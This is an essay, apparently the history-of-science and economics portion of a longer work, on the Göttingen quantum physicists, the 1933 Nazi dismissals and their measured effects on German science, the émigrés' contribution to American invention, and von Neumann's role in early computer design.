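Dirac was 23 and had no close contact with the Göttingen physicists. In early September his supervisor, Ralph Fowler, gave him the proofs of Heisenberg's paper, which he found difficult. He then noticed that the difference xy − yx behaves like the Poisson bracket, an expression that astronomers and physicists had used since the early nineteenth century to calculate how one quantity changes with another. He set the two equal, apart from a factor of ih/2π, and immediately obtained Born's formula and the equations of motion. Born, who read Dirac's paper in America, had never heard of him.

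One very able physicist, Dirac, did in about two months roughly what Born and Jordan did together. But he started from Heisenberg's Göttingen paper, so his case is poor evidence that Göttingen was unnecessary. It mostly shows that others could have finished the work once Heisenberg had written that paper.

Schrödinger started from the French physicist Louis de Broglie's 1924 proposal that a moving particle has a wavelength equal to Planck's constant divided by its momentum. Just as a violin string fixed at both ends can sound only certain notes, Schrödinger's equation for the wave of a bound electron has acceptable solutions only at certain energies. For hydrogen, these matched the energies Bohr had calculated. Schrödinger knew of Heisenberg's theory but said its algebra repelled him. Most physicists preferred Schrödinger's version because they already knew how to solve wave equations. Sommerfeld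 remarked that he believed in Heisenberg's theory but used Schrödinger's for calculations.

Schrödinger had no concentrated group around him, but he did have help from two colleagues in Zurich who had both worked in Göttingen. Debye is said to have told him, after a talk on de Broglie, that a proper theory of waves needed a wave equation. Hermann Weyl, a former student of Hilbert's, helped him solve his equation for hydrogen.

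Schrödinger's first paper reached its journal two days short of six months after Heisenberg's. If nobody in Göttingen had been working on the problem, physicists would probably have had a usable quantum mechanics about half a year later. Measured by that delay, Göttingen's contribution to the basic equations was small, although they are among the most important in physics.

Göttingen may have missed a chance to discover wave mechanics before Schrödinger. The American physicist Edward Condon, who visited in 1926, recounted that Born and Heisenberg had asked Hilbert for help with their matrices. Hilbert replied that he had met such matrices only as by-products of differential equations and advised them to look for the equation. They thought this a silly idea, and he later enjoyed telling them that they could have beaten Schrödinger by six months. Condon's story is second-hand and may be embellished.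 If it is right, the physicists gained less than they could have from having a mathematician of Hilbert's calibre nearby, because they did not take his advice.

The group's best claim to an original contribution is Born's interpretation of Schrödinger's wave, from the summer of 1926. Schrödinger thought the wave was the electron itself, smeared out in space. Born used the wave equation to study collisions between particles and concluded that the square of the wave's size gives the probability of finding the particle in a given place. He said later that Franck's collision experiments, which he saw every day, had convinced him that particles could not be abolished. This looks like a peer effect, from an experimenter to a theorist in the same building. It is hard to say how long others would have taken to reach Born's interpretation. Dirac, at least, was close, since he and Jordan independently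 submitted a general theory covering both forms of quantum mechanics within a week of each other that December.

Göttingen's success attracted more talented people than Born could easily look after. Dirac and the American J. Robert Oppenheimer lodged in the same house in 1927, and Teller, Wigner and von Neumann all spent time in the town. Born found it exhausting to keep up with them, and in 1928–29 he came close to a nervous breakdown and went to a sanatorium.

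The group could also be stubborn. In 1930 Born and Jordan published the promised Volume 2, which avoided differential equations as far as possible and left wave mechanics for a third volume that they never wrote. Pauli's review praised only the printing and the paper, and Born eventually admitted that Pauli was right.

### Money, appointments and "research politics"

The historian Arne Schirrmacher thinks accounts of quantum theory pay too much attention to genius. In *Hilbert and Quantum Physics* (1999), he argues that "research politics", meaning decisions to move money, posts and people towards or away from a field, better explains Göttingen's rise. He examines whom the university appointed, what its leading researchers turned their attention to, and how they spent their funds. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, summarising his work, says Hilbert shifted resources from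 the well-supported mathematicians towards quantum physics and able people in it.

Schirrmacher's main example is the search for a successor to Riecke, who asked to retire in 1914. The faculty clearly favored quantum research. Its first list consisted of Wilhelm Wien, Friedrich Paschen, Johannes Stark and Pieter Zeeman, who had all done important work on radiation or spectra, the main experimental evidence for quantum theory. But the ministry in Berlin later suggested Wolfgang Gaede, which Schirrmacher cites as a sign that it did not regard quantum physicists as the obvious choice.

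The plan then went wrong. The ministry thought it hopeless to approach Wien. Paschen signed an agreement for 8,400 marks a year, compared with 6,500 at Tübingen, but then tried to get more and stayed at Tübingen. Even Stark's supporters did not want him in their own laboratories. In December 1915 Wien warned the ministry that appointing a young mediocrity would paralyse Göttingen physics for more than a generation. He had Franck and Pohl in mind, among others. Göttingen eventually appointed both, and Franck shared the Nobel Prize for 1925.

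Research politics explains quite well why a small, poor physics faculty was working on the quantum at all, but much less well why it ended up with these particular people, since Wien, Paschen and Sommerfeld would all have been ahead of them if they had come. Even an expert as good as Wien could not tell which young physicists were worth having, so careful selection may not be a reliable way to build such a group.

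The thesis also doesn't explain the breakthrough itself. Schirrmacher's 1999 paper stops in 1924 and expressly leaves out the construction of quantum mechanics. His later book continues to 1926 and, in Meyer-Spasche's summary, describes "five avenues" rather than a single route. This view has some merit, because the idea had a long history in Göttingen. Born was already writing to Hilbert about "our attempt at a quantum mechanics" in 1915. But Munich and Copenhagen had also made the atom a priority, and Berlin had Max Planck and Albert Einstein. Research politics can explain why Göttingen was one of the four or five places where the breakthrough was likely, but the step Heisenberg took on Helgoland is hard to explain without something like genius. The physicist and Nobel laureate Steven Weinberg called Heisenberg's paper "pure magic" after trying several times to follow its reasoning.

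Money mattered mainly because it paid for people and travel. A fellowship from the International Education Board, one of the Rockefeller charities, funded Heisenberg's winter in Copenhagen and was probably the most useful Rockefeller money that Göttingen physics received.

The much larger Rockefeller gift, a new building for the mathematicians, came too late to help. It opened in December 1929, four years after the three-man paper, with lecture rooms, a library and space for visiting scholars. A local newspaper called it "Felix Klein's idea - Rockefeller's money". According to the University of Göttingen's *Construction of the Mathematical Institute*, the Prussian government had hesitated to accept the gift because it would have to pay for the upkeep. The money followed the success, but anyone who compared Göttingen's facilities in 1930 with its discoveries could easily assume the reverse.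 The mathematicians had used the building for little more than three years when the Nazi government began dismissing them.

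## What German science lost after the dismissals of 1933

On 7 April 1933, just over two months after the Nazi Party came to power, the German government passed the Law for the Restoration of the Professional Civil Service. Most professors were civil servants, and further ordinances extended the law to university staff who were not. Under Paragraph 3, anyone "not of Aryan descent" had to retire, including practising Christians with one Jewish grandparent. Paragraph 4 allowed the government to dismiss people for their political past, and all members of the Communist Party lost their posts.

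At first the law exempted people who had held their posts since August 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it. The exemptions ended in 1935, but many exempt people had already resigned, including the Nobel laureates James Franck, a physicist at Göttingen, and Fritz Haber, a chemist.

An early count, which Waldinger (2010) cites in *Quality Matters*, put the dismissals of 1933 and 1934 at 1,111, about 15 per cent of all university researchers. Jews made up about 0.7 per cent of the German population at the time. The law therefore did far more damage to the universities than to most other employers of educated people, and it removed many of their best scientists. The economist Fabian Waldinger gives these figures in his study of dismissals and bombing:

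| | Share of scientists dismissed | Their share of papers in top journals before 1933 | Their share of citations to papers from before 1933 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 15.0% | 23.8% | 64% |
| Chemistry | 14.1% | 22.0% | 23.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.7% | 31.0% | 61.3% |

By these shares, the dismissed physicists had about ten times as many citations per head as the physicists who stayed. The ratio was less than two in chemistry and about seven in mathematics. The mathematics figure depends on how citations are counted. Waldinger's 2010 article, which covers papers from 1925 to 1932, gives the dismissed mathematicians 47 per cent of the citations, or about four times as many per head. A few individuals also have a large effect. The most cited mathematician in the data is John von Neumann, whom Waldinger counts among the dismissed although he had already taken a post in the United States.

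Göttingen's mathematics department suffered the most of any, losing 10 of its 17 mathematicians. The university also lost 40 per cent of its physicists, including Max Born, but none of its chemists. Richard Courant went to New York University, and Emmy Noether went to Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania. Hermann Weyl, David Hilbert's successor, moved to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to The Conversation, an online magazine written by academics, only one full professor of mathematics stayed at Göttingen beyond 1934.

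Hilbert had retired but still lived in Göttingen. At a banquet in 1934, the Nazi education minister, Bernhard Rust, asked him how mathematics was doing there now that it was free of Jewish influence. Hilbert answered that there was no mathematics there any more. Several versions of his reply survive. It was an exaggeration, since seven of the 17 mathematicians had kept their posts.

### Why economists study the dismissals

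To learn how the dismissals affected the people who remained, we need to compare damaged departments such as Göttingen's with departments that lost nobody. Of Germany's 33 mathematics departments, 15 had no dismissals in 1933 or 1934.

Economists call an event like this a natural experiment because the Nazi government chose its victims by ancestry and politics, not by how well their colleagues were doing. That largely avoids the problem of selection. It also largely avoids the mistake of crediting colleagues when something else, such as a new laboratory the economist doesn't know about, made everybody in a department more productive at once.

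The basic method compares how output per professor changed in departments with and without dismissals. Suppose it fell by 20 per cent in departments with dismissals and by 15 per cent in the others. Only the five-point difference would count as an effect of the dismissals, since the other 15 points could reflect anything that affected the whole country, such as Nazi education policy. The affected departments were larger and better to begin with, but that doesn't matter because the method compares each department with its own past. The comparison does require that the two groups would have followed the same path without the dismissals. Waldinger checked this in several ways and found that their trends before 1933 were similar.

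The shock also lasted long enough to study, because most vacancies took years to fill. The government had officially retired the dismissed professors, so the German states owed them pensions and did not want to pay both a pension and a successor's salary for the same chair.

### Doctoral students

In a 2010 study, Waldinger followed 690 students who took doctorates in mathematics at German universities between 1923 and 1938. He scored each professor by adding up the citations to their papers in leading journals from 1925 to 1932 and dividing by the eight years. He measured a department's quality by its professors' average score, which changed only when a professor arrived or left.

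The dismissals raised this average in ten of the 18 departments that lost mathematicians, because the people who left had been below it. This helped Waldinger separate the effect of losing good teachers from the effect of having fewer teachers.

About 30 per cent of students from the ten best departments published their dissertation in a top journal, compared with 18 per cent of those from other departments. Part of that gap arose because ambitious students moved to Göttingen or Berlin to finish their degrees. Waldinger therefore used only the changes in department quality that the dismissals had caused. An increase of one standard deviation (the typical spread between departments) in department quality raised a student's chance of publishing in a top journal by 13 percentage points, which is large compared with the average chance of 24 per cent.

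The effect also lasted throughout the students' careers. The same increase in quality raised their chance of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points, from an average of 19 per cent, and added 6.3 lifetime citations, compared with an average of 11. The chance of having any citations at all rose by 16 percentage points, so the increase in citations did not come only from a few very successful students.

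Students changed university about once on average. If the ablest avoided the damaged departments after 1933, the study's estimate of the effect of losing teachers would be too large. The departure of Jewish students does not explain the result, since it held when Waldinger excluded them.

### The professors who stayed

The same dismissals had no visible effect on the output of established scientists. Waldinger (2012), in *Peer effects in science*, studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities between 1925 and 1938. In all three subjects, he found no sign that those who lost local colleagues did worse after 1933 than those who lost none, even when the lost colleagues were very good scientists.

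In his 2009 draft of *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger used a regression, a statistical technique for separating several influences, to relate the number of papers a scientist published each year to the quality and number of his colleagues. The regression allowed for the scientist's age and usual output, the year, and permanent differences between departments. Waldinger still found no effect when he defined colleagues more narrowly, so that a theoretical physicist's peers were only the other theoretical physicists in the department.

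Professors in the same department rarely wrote papers together. Only about 4 per cent of physics papers had a co-author on the staff of the same university, compared with 5 per cent in chemistry and 3 per cent in mathematics. Scientists also exchanged ideas in frequent letters to colleagues elsewhere, as Heisenberg did with Pauli.

The drafts did find an effect among co-authors, wherever they worked. Losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. The effect appeared only in pairs who had published together in the previous four years. Some of this loss was the papers the two would have written together. But Waldinger's 2008 draft of *Peer Effects in Science* reports that scientists who lost a very good co-author also published fewer papers that did not involve him, which suggests that they had lost useful advice.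 The abstract of the published article does not mention the co-author results, so they deserve less weight than the finding about departments.

The dismissals might also have helped the scientists who stayed by freeing money and senior posts, which could have hidden a loss from having weaker colleagues. Waldinger concluded that changes in funding and incentives were unlikely to explain his result.

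A more serious limitation is that the study measures an average over many ordinary departments. A peer effect like Franck's influence on Born could be very important to physics yet too rare to show up in the publication counts of hundreds of scientists. One can reasonably conclude that good colleagues did little for the typical professor's output over five years, but not that they never mattered.

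### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

In his 2016 article, Waldinger extended the data to 1980, added Austrian universities, and compared the dismissals with the wartime bombing of university buildings.

Bombing is a good natural experiment because it was so inaccurate that the quality of a university's chemists had no effect on whether their institute was hit. Britain's Royal Air Force flew mostly at night, and only about one bomber in five got within five miles of its destination. A raid on Karlsruhe and Stuttgart in October 1941 also hit 25 other cities. From 1942 the British bombed whole cities more intensively, aiming roughly at their centres, where many universities stood.

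Waldinger's regression related changes in a department's output to the percentage of its scientists who were dismissed and the percentage of its buildings destroyed by bombs. Including both let Waldinger estimate each effect separately, even for departments that had suffered both. Losing 10 per cent of its scientists was found to reduce a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10 per cent of its buildings reduced it by 0.05. If output followed a normal distribution, the first loss would move a department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second would move it to the 48th.

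The difference grew over time. Departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980, when the data end. In an article for the London School of Economics, Waldinger wrote that the bombed departments had recovered by 1961. By 1970 they were doing slightly better than they otherwise would have, perhaps because they had modernised when they rebuilt.

Losing a star scientist, one in the top 5 per cent, was much worse. It reduced a department's output by between 0.7 and 1.6 standard deviations in the long run. On the same rough scale, a median department would fall to somewhere between the 24th and the 5th percentile.

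Waldinger estimates that the dismissals reduced the affected departments' output in top journals by 9,576 papers between 1933 and 1980, or about a third. Bombing reduced output by 1,028 papers, or about 6 per cent, between 1944 and 1980. The dismissed scientists themselves published only 1,181 such papers after 1933, so most of the estimated loss must be work that later members of their departments would have done. The dismissed mathematicians, for example, were 43 on average, so most would have retired well before 1980 and their successors would have held the posts for many years.

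Estimates over such a long period are less reliable than short-run ones because many other things happened to German universities. The University of Berlin, for example, lost five of its 13 mathematicians in 1933 and 1934, but after 1945 it was also in the Soviet sector of a divided city.

The estimated effect of damage to buildings was almost the same in all three subjects. This is puzzling, because bombing should have hurt chemists more than mathematicians, who need little more than a library and a blackboard. The samples may have been too small to detect a difference, or the share of ruined buildings may be a poor guide to the equipment lost.

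These departments used cheap equipment by later standards. After an air raid badly damaged the University of Cologne's Institute of Applied Physics, the claim for all its losses came to little more than $800,000 in 2011 prices. A government with the money could replace such a laboratory within a few years, but it could not replace a physicist like Max Born. The result therefore applies best to university research in which skilled people were scarcer than equipment. We can infer very little from it about projects like the atomic bomb, which depended on enormous factories. Waldinger measured only journal papers and their citations, so the study does not cover weapons or other secret work.

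### Why departments declined when their professors did not

Departments declined for decades even though the professors who stayed were as productive as before, partly because less productive scientists replaced the stars who had left. Suppose one professor in a department of ten writes ten papers a year and the others write one each, for a total of 19. If the star is replaced by someone who writes one paper a year, the total falls to ten, with no change in the output of the other nine.

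This would explain a lasting decline only if later appointments were also weaker than they would otherwise have been. Waldinger found that they were. In an interview for Clarivate's *Web of Science Backfiles Illuminate a Dark Past*, he said that once a department loses its superstars, the quality of its hires collapses and does not recover. He suggested that good scientists no longer wanted to join these departments, or that the remaining professors were worse at recognising talent.

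Modern evidence from Italy supports the same conclusion. In 2004 the Italian government introduced a tax break to attract researchers from abroad. Creanza's *'Returning Brains'* examined data on 90 percent of Italian faculty from 2000 to 2020 and found that hiring more productive researchers raised the average productivity of their academic group. About half of the improvement came from the new researchers' own work. Most of the rest came from other good researchers joining the group, and little came from existing members becoming more productive.

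The other part of the explanation is that young mathematicians, who had no reputation or network of correspondents, depended heavily on the professors in their department. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* gives this as the reason a department's quality mattered to doctoral students but not to professors. A department that trained its students badly in 1935 would also have had fewer good candidates of its own to appoint in 1950.

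Attracting good recruits is very valuable to a university, but most of what it gains is work they would otherwise have done elsewhere. A physicist who turned down Göttingen in 1950 might have gone to a German university that had lost nobody in 1933. His papers would then have widened the gap between the affected and unaffected departments, although Germany as a whole had lost nothing. For this reason, the figure of 9,576 papers probably overstates the national loss. The loss to the world was smaller still, because many of the dismissed scientists continued to work and teach abroad.

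Waldinger notes that careful quantitative studies have found that the dismissals contributed only mildly to the United States overtaking Germany in science. Popular histories often treat the dismissals as the main reason.

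## What the émigrés added to American invention and science

The United States took in more of the scholars dismissed by the Nazis than any other country. In *Persecution and Escape*, Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2024) traced 1,370 academics of Jewish origin who lost their posts in Germany. At the start of 1945, 473 of them were in the United States and 246 in Britain, with smaller numbers in Palestine, Switzerland, Turkey and elsewhere. About four in five had emigrated by then, compared with about half of German Jews generally. The Nazis murdered 6 per cent of the academics or drove them to their deaths.

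### Visas, jobs and former colleagues

American law allowed 25,957 immigrants a year from Germany, according to Moment's *When the Ivory Tower Closed Its Gates* (2020). Professors could come outside this quota if they had an offer from an American university and had taught for the previous two years. Many had lost their posts in 1933, so by the mid-1930s they no longer met the teaching requirement. Laurel Leff, who wrote a history of the refugee scholars, told Inside Higher Ed that only 944 people received visas under this exemption between 1933 and 1941. Others came under the ordinary quota, which went unfilled in most years because consuls rejected applicants.

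Refugee scholars often found it harder to get a job offer than a visa. More than 2,000 American professors, almost 10 per cent of the total, had lost their jobs because of the Depression between 1930 and 1933, according to Epstein's *Refugee Scholars*. Antisemitism made jobs even harder to get. Hamilton College would consider only "Aryans", Leff said, and some departments would employ one Jew but not two. Universities also worried that young refugees would compete with American scholars and that old ones would soon need pensions. The main American relief committee received some 6,000 appeals from across Europe and helped 335 people, according to the New York Public Library, which holds its records.

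Knowing somebody who had already left helped a great deal. Richard Courant, who had run the mathematics institute at Göttingen, found the young mathematician Fritz John a temporary place at Cambridge. After moving to New York University, Courant helped John get a permanent post in Kentucky and later brought him to New York.

To measure how much such contacts helped, Becker and colleagues compared academics in the same subject and city who had overlapped with different people between 1929 and 1933. Stefan Cohn-Vossen, for example, left Göttingen for Cologne in 1930 and emigrated soon after Hitler came to power. Mathematicians who had joined Göttingen before he left therefore had one more contact abroad than those who came later. An academic with ten more former colleagues who had emigrated by the start of 1935 was 5 percentage points more likely to have escaped by 1939. Among academics still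 in Germany at the start of 1935, slightly fewer than half got out by 1939, and the difference was about 14 points.

People with many early émigrés among their colleagues might also have been better connected in other ways. To account for this, Becker and coauthors used the exemptions in the dismissal law, which delayed some dismissals until 1935. They found that having colleagues who were dismissed early, and so had a reason to leave early, raised a person's chance of escape by about as much as the simpler comparison suggested.

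Early émigrés in the United States or Britain also made their former colleagues more likely to go there and less likely to go elsewhere. These contacts mattered less in the natural sciences and medicine than in the humanities and social sciences, probably because a stranger can judge a chemist's publications more easily than a philosopher's. Still, scientists needed a visa and a job to move to the United States, and knowing the right person helped with both, so the Germans who arrived were not simply the best in their fields.

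### Chemistry and patents

In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) measured the refugees' contribution to American chemistry. They chose chemistry because patents record its inventions unusually well. Rivals can analyse a new compound and copy it, so chemists have a strong reason to patent their inventions rather than rely on secrecy.

Moser and colleagues searched for American patents from 1920 to 1970 held by any of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. The US Patent Office sorts inventions into classes, such as electrolysis, and these chemists had patents in 166 of them. In 60 classes, at least one patent belonged to a dismissed professor who had moved to the United States. They compared these with the other 106, where only other German chemists had patents, because German chemists led the world and American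 invention might have grown quickly in any field they worked in. They then counted patents by American inventors, excluding the émigrés' own.

| Average per field per year | 60 émigré fields | 106 comparison fields |
|---|---|---|
| Patents by US inventors, 1920–32 | 149 | 218 |
| Patents by US inventors, 1933–70 | 287 | 249 |
| First-time US inventors, 1920–32 | 92 | 144 |
| First-time US inventors, 1933–70 | 112 | 109 |

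Patents rose by 138 a year in the émigré fields and by about 30 in the comparison fields, a gap of 108. The gap fell to 75, or 31 per cent of the average in the comparison fields, after allowing for a field's age, foreign patenting in it and agreements between firms to share patents. The version published in 2014 gives the same percentage.

The émigrés may have moved into fields that would have grown without them. A field that produced thousands of patents in the 1950s was also more likely to include one by an émigré, because more people were working in it. Moser and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts which fields the émigrés worked in but should have no other connection with later American invention. Their instrument was whether any dismissed chemist, wherever he later went, had an American patent in the field before 1933. Chemists choosing research topics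 before then could not have known which fields would flourish in the United States afterward.

American inventors produced about 58 more patents a year in each field where dismissed chemists had worked. Those fields were only 34 percentage points more likely than the rest to become émigré fields, so dividing 58 by 0.34 gives the effect per émigré field, an increase of about 170 patents a year, or 71 per cent.

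Moser and colleagues think the 71 per cent estimate is higher than the 31 per cent one because the United States received less promising chemists, in less promising fields. Many refugees tried Britain first, and American employers were reluctant to take Jewish organic chemists. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. The explanation is plausible, but the 71 per cent estimate is very imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 23 to 118 per cent, which includes 31.

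Even 31 per cent may be too high. When Moser and colleagues allowed for each field continuing its earlier trend, many estimates for individual years were no longer statistically significant. They acknowledge that their analysis based on the dismissed chemists' earlier fields may overstate the effect for this reason.

The size of the effect is also hard to take literally. Only 13 émigré professors had any American patents, and those patents define all 60 fields. An extra 75 patents a year in each field comes to about 4,500, or roughly 3,000 separate patents, since many belong to more than one class. Moser and colleagues suggest that the professors' fields are a proxy for those of a much larger migration. They found 34 younger German chemists who also came to the United States, and two-thirds of this group's patents after 1933 were solely in émigré fields. The biographical dictionaries probably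 missed many more. The study is therefore better evidence that the whole migration helped American chemistry than that a few professors transformed it.

### Newcomers, not established inventors

The émigrés did not make established American inventors more productive. Moser and colleagues followed 210,410 people who had patented before 1933. Those who had worked mostly in émigré fields had a 1.5 per cent chance of patenting in any later year, against 1.3 per cent for those who had worked mostly in other fields. After the researchers adjusted for career stage, inventors in émigré fields did very slightly worse.

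The growth came from people entering the émigré fields, which had about 58 more entrants per field per year than the comparison fields. Three-quarters of these entrants had never patented in any of the 166 fields. Moser and colleagues conclude that the émigrés increased total invention and did not just draw inventors away from other fields.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because young chemists with no patents still have to choose a field. In the table, the number of first-time inventors fell by 35 a year in the comparison fields and rose by only 20 in the émigré fields. Part of the fall occurs because the data start in 1920, when every inventor counts as new. But some newcomers may have chosen an émigré field over one of the others, and the study can't show how many.

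The émigrés' influence seems to have spread through their collaborators. Forty-seven people shared a patent with an émigré. They had 8 patents before 1933 and 568 afterwards, most of them in the émigrés' fields and without the émigré as co-inventor. Young collaborators would have patented more as they got older anyway, but the concentration in those fields suggests they learned something from the émigrés. Arnold Weissberger, for instance, went to Kodak in Rochester, New York, after failing to get a university post in Britain, where he was also thought "unsuitable for industry". In 1944 he and a colleague, Henry Dudley Porter, received a patent on making couplers, the chemicals that form the dyes in colour film.

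This fits what happened in Germany, where losing good professors harmed doctoral students but had no visible effect on established scientists. In both countries, great scientists seem to have most helped people who had not yet settled on a line of work.

### Soviet mathematicians after 1991

A later migration had a much less favorable effect on scientists already in the United States. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Those 336 were exceptionally good and had published about 18 papers each between 1978 and 1991, compared with 7 for the average American mathematician.

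Borjas and Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), relied on the different specialities that Soviet and American mathematicians had developed during decades of isolation. Soviet mathematicians had published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. An American who worked on integral equations therefore faced many new competitors, while a statistician faced very few.

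Borjas and Doran scored each American mathematician by how closely his mix of subjects matched the Soviet one. After 1992, a perfect match meant 0.13 fewer papers a year than no match. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output in that period. Few Americans were close to a perfect match, so the typical loss was much smaller. But the quarter with the closest matches also wrote fewer highly cited papers, and young mathematicians in Soviet-style subjects became much more likely to stop publishing.

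Total output hardly changed. Borjas and Doran used the Americans' earlier careers to predict their output from 1992 to 1999 at about 9,480 papers a year. The Americans actually published 8,875 a year, and the émigrés added 371. The remaining shortfall was too small to distinguish from chance. A second estimate, which ran to 2008, showed a small gain that was also too small to distinguish from chance.

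The Soviet mathematicians who emigrated brought useful ideas. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. The émigrés' doctoral students also published more than other students. But there were very few extra jobs. Full-time faculty in American departments that granted doctorates grew only from 6,008 to 6,147 between 1990–91 and 1994–95, and the leading departments shrank. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help settle the émigrés, and all of them refused.

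Journal space was limited too, so a mathematician could lose out even to a Soviet rival who had stayed in the Soviet Union. Borjas and Doran compared countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had settled, and also where mathematicians published more in international journals.

Limits of this kind probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. The Patent Office doesn't cap the number of patents it grants, and a chemical company that expects to profit from a new product can hire more chemists. A mathematics department limited to twenty posts can hire an émigré only by not hiring somebody else. Neither study found that established researchers gained, so the main difference is whether there was room for new people. The comparison is imperfect because papers and patents measure different things, and the chemistry data cover 37 years that include the long post-war boom.

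American universities in the 1930s were more like the mathematics departments of the 1990s than the chemical industry, so their fear that refugees would displace young Americans was not absurd, although Leff argues that it often served as cover for prejudice. The relief committee reduced the conflict by giving grants to universities that employed refugees, a kind of outside funding that Harvard failed to find sixty years later.

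### How much of America's rise was due to the émigrés

Patents do not cover most of the work that made the émigrés famous. Mathematical theorems cannot be patented. Émigré physicists, including those who worked on the atomic bomb, rarely patented their findings and often had to keep them secret, so Moser and colleagues left out physics.

For mathematics, the best evidence of the émigrés' contribution is the opinion of people who were there. Raymond Fosdick, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote that Hitler could hardly have done more if he had meant to make America "the world's great mathematical center". He listed Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, New York University, Brown and Harvard among the places that had benefited. His foundation had helped pay for refugees' posts, so he had some reason to want to see them as a success, but few historians would dispute that American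 mathematics gained a great deal.

It is much less clear that American science would have stayed behind without the émigrés. By 1933 Americans had built the first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, and discovered heavy hydrogen and the positron. J. Robert Oppenheimer had brought quantum mechanics back from Göttingen and was teaching it in California. American universities had also recruited von Neumann, Wigner and von Kármán before Hitler took power. So many refugees wanted to come partly because the country already had some of the world's leading universities.

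American chemistry had also learned from Germany without German chemists having to move to the United States. During the First World War the US government took over German-owned patents and let American firms use them. An earlier study by Moser and Voena found that American invention afterwards rose by 20 per cent in the areas of chemistry where firms gained this access. The figure isn't directly comparable with the 31 per cent for the émigrés, because it covers narrower categories of invention, but it suggests that part of what the United States took from Germany came from written knowledge.

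The émigré study can't show how much of the overall rise the refugees caused, because it compares some fields with others. That comparison leaves out anything that helped all of American chemistry at once, such as government spending during the war.

The timing also suggests that the effect was gradual. The gap in patenting between émigré fields and other fields was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, when the average émigré professor was retiring and the Americans who had learned from the émigrés were in mid-career. The historian Howard Sachar, by contrast, wrote that émigré chemists "almost immediately" made the United States the world leader in the chemistry of life.

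## What John von Neumann added to computing, game theory and weapons design

The studies of émigré chemists and mathematicians measured whole groups, so they cannot show what one person added. To judge that, we have to look at each piece of a person's work and ask who else was close to doing it. John von Neumann is a good test case because many people regard him as the most gifted scientist of his century, and he is the usual choice in thought experiments about cloning a genius. He moved from Germany to Princeton in 1930, joined the new Institute for Advanced Study in 1933 and died of cancer in 1957, aged 53.

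His friend, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, wrote that von Neumann could turn a physicist's problem into mathematics almost instantly and then translate the answer back, an ability Ulam thought rare among mathematicians. This ability helped him join work that others had already started in computing, game theory and weapons design, so we can estimate how far they would have got without him.

### The stored-program computer

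Between 1943 and 1945, J. Presper Eckert, John Mauchly and their colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, the first programmable electronic computer, for the US Army. Its operators had to plug in cables and set switches by hand to give it a new problem. Herman Goldstine, a mathematician who managed the project for the Army, introduced von Neumann to the machine in the summer of 1944, according to *Neutronics Calculation Advances at Los Alamos* (2021). Von Neumann was soon helping the team plan ENIAC's successor, EDVAC.

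In the spring of 1945, von Neumann wrote the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. The machine he described would keep its program in the same electronic memory as its data, with each instruction written as a number. It would fetch an instruction, carry it out and go on to the next, unless the instruction was a jump to another place in the program. An operator could change the program by loading different numbers, without rewiring the machine. This design, called the stored-program computer, was standard by the mid-1950s.

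Engineers liked von Neumann's computer design mainly because it was simple (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014, *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*). ENIAC had almost 18,000 vacuum tubes, which were bulky and unreliable. About 11,000 of them went into a high-speed memory that held only 200 decimal digits. ENIAC also had many separate circuits for addition. Von Neumann proposed a single adder and a machine that did one thing at a time. EDSAC, a Cambridge University computer that followed this approach, needed about 3,000 tubes, and the Manchester Mark 1 needed about 1,300.

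Von Neumann took simplicity too far in places. His EDVAC had no instruction for "jump only if this condition holds", so to stop repeating a calculation, a program would have had to alter the address inside one of its own instructions. The people who built real machines added the conditional jump.

#### Eckert and Mauchly

Eckert and Mauchly said that von Neumann had merely written up the team's ideas. Eckert had invented the mercury delay line, a cheap form of memory without which the new design would have been impractical. In a 1946 lecture, Eckert justified storing programs electronically on the practical ground that a large, cheap memory made separate hardware for the instructions pointless. Arthur Burks, another member of the ENIAC team, thought von Neumann's part was crucial because he set the engineering details aside and produced the first coherent plan for the whole machine.

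In the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Thomas Haigh and Mark Priestley call the surviving evidence on this dispute inconclusive. Eckert gave his lecture a year after the *First Draft*, so it can't prove he had the idea first. But his argument needs no advanced mathematics, and an engineer who had struggled with ENIAC's cables would probably have reached it on his own. The plan's logical structure is harder to imagine without von Neumann.

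#### Turing

The universal machine in Alan Turing's 1936 paper imitated another machine by reading a description of it from the tape. The philosopher Jack Copeland argues that von Neumann took the basic idea of the computer from this paper and repeatedly acknowledged this.

Priestley found better evidence in Goldstine's papers, which include a typescript of three lectures that von Neumann wrote in the summer or autumn of 1945. The lectures contain a clear account of Turing's universal machine, the earliest by another author that Haigh and Priestley know of. But von Neumann presented it as a theory of what machines can compute, and warned that the comparison with a real computer fails because nobody can wait for ever for an answer. He gave more than twice as much space to a theory of idealised nerve cells, and used that theory's notation to draw circuits. Haigh and Priestley can't identify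 any important feature of the EDVAC design that he could have learned only from Turing.

Turing read the *First Draft* and then designed a computer, the ACE, for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. It handled instructions quite differently from EDVAC, which suggests he did not need von Neumann's ideas to work out how a computer should operate. Groups at Harvard and Bell Labs had begun building automatic computers without knowing Turing's work.

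#### Free circulation

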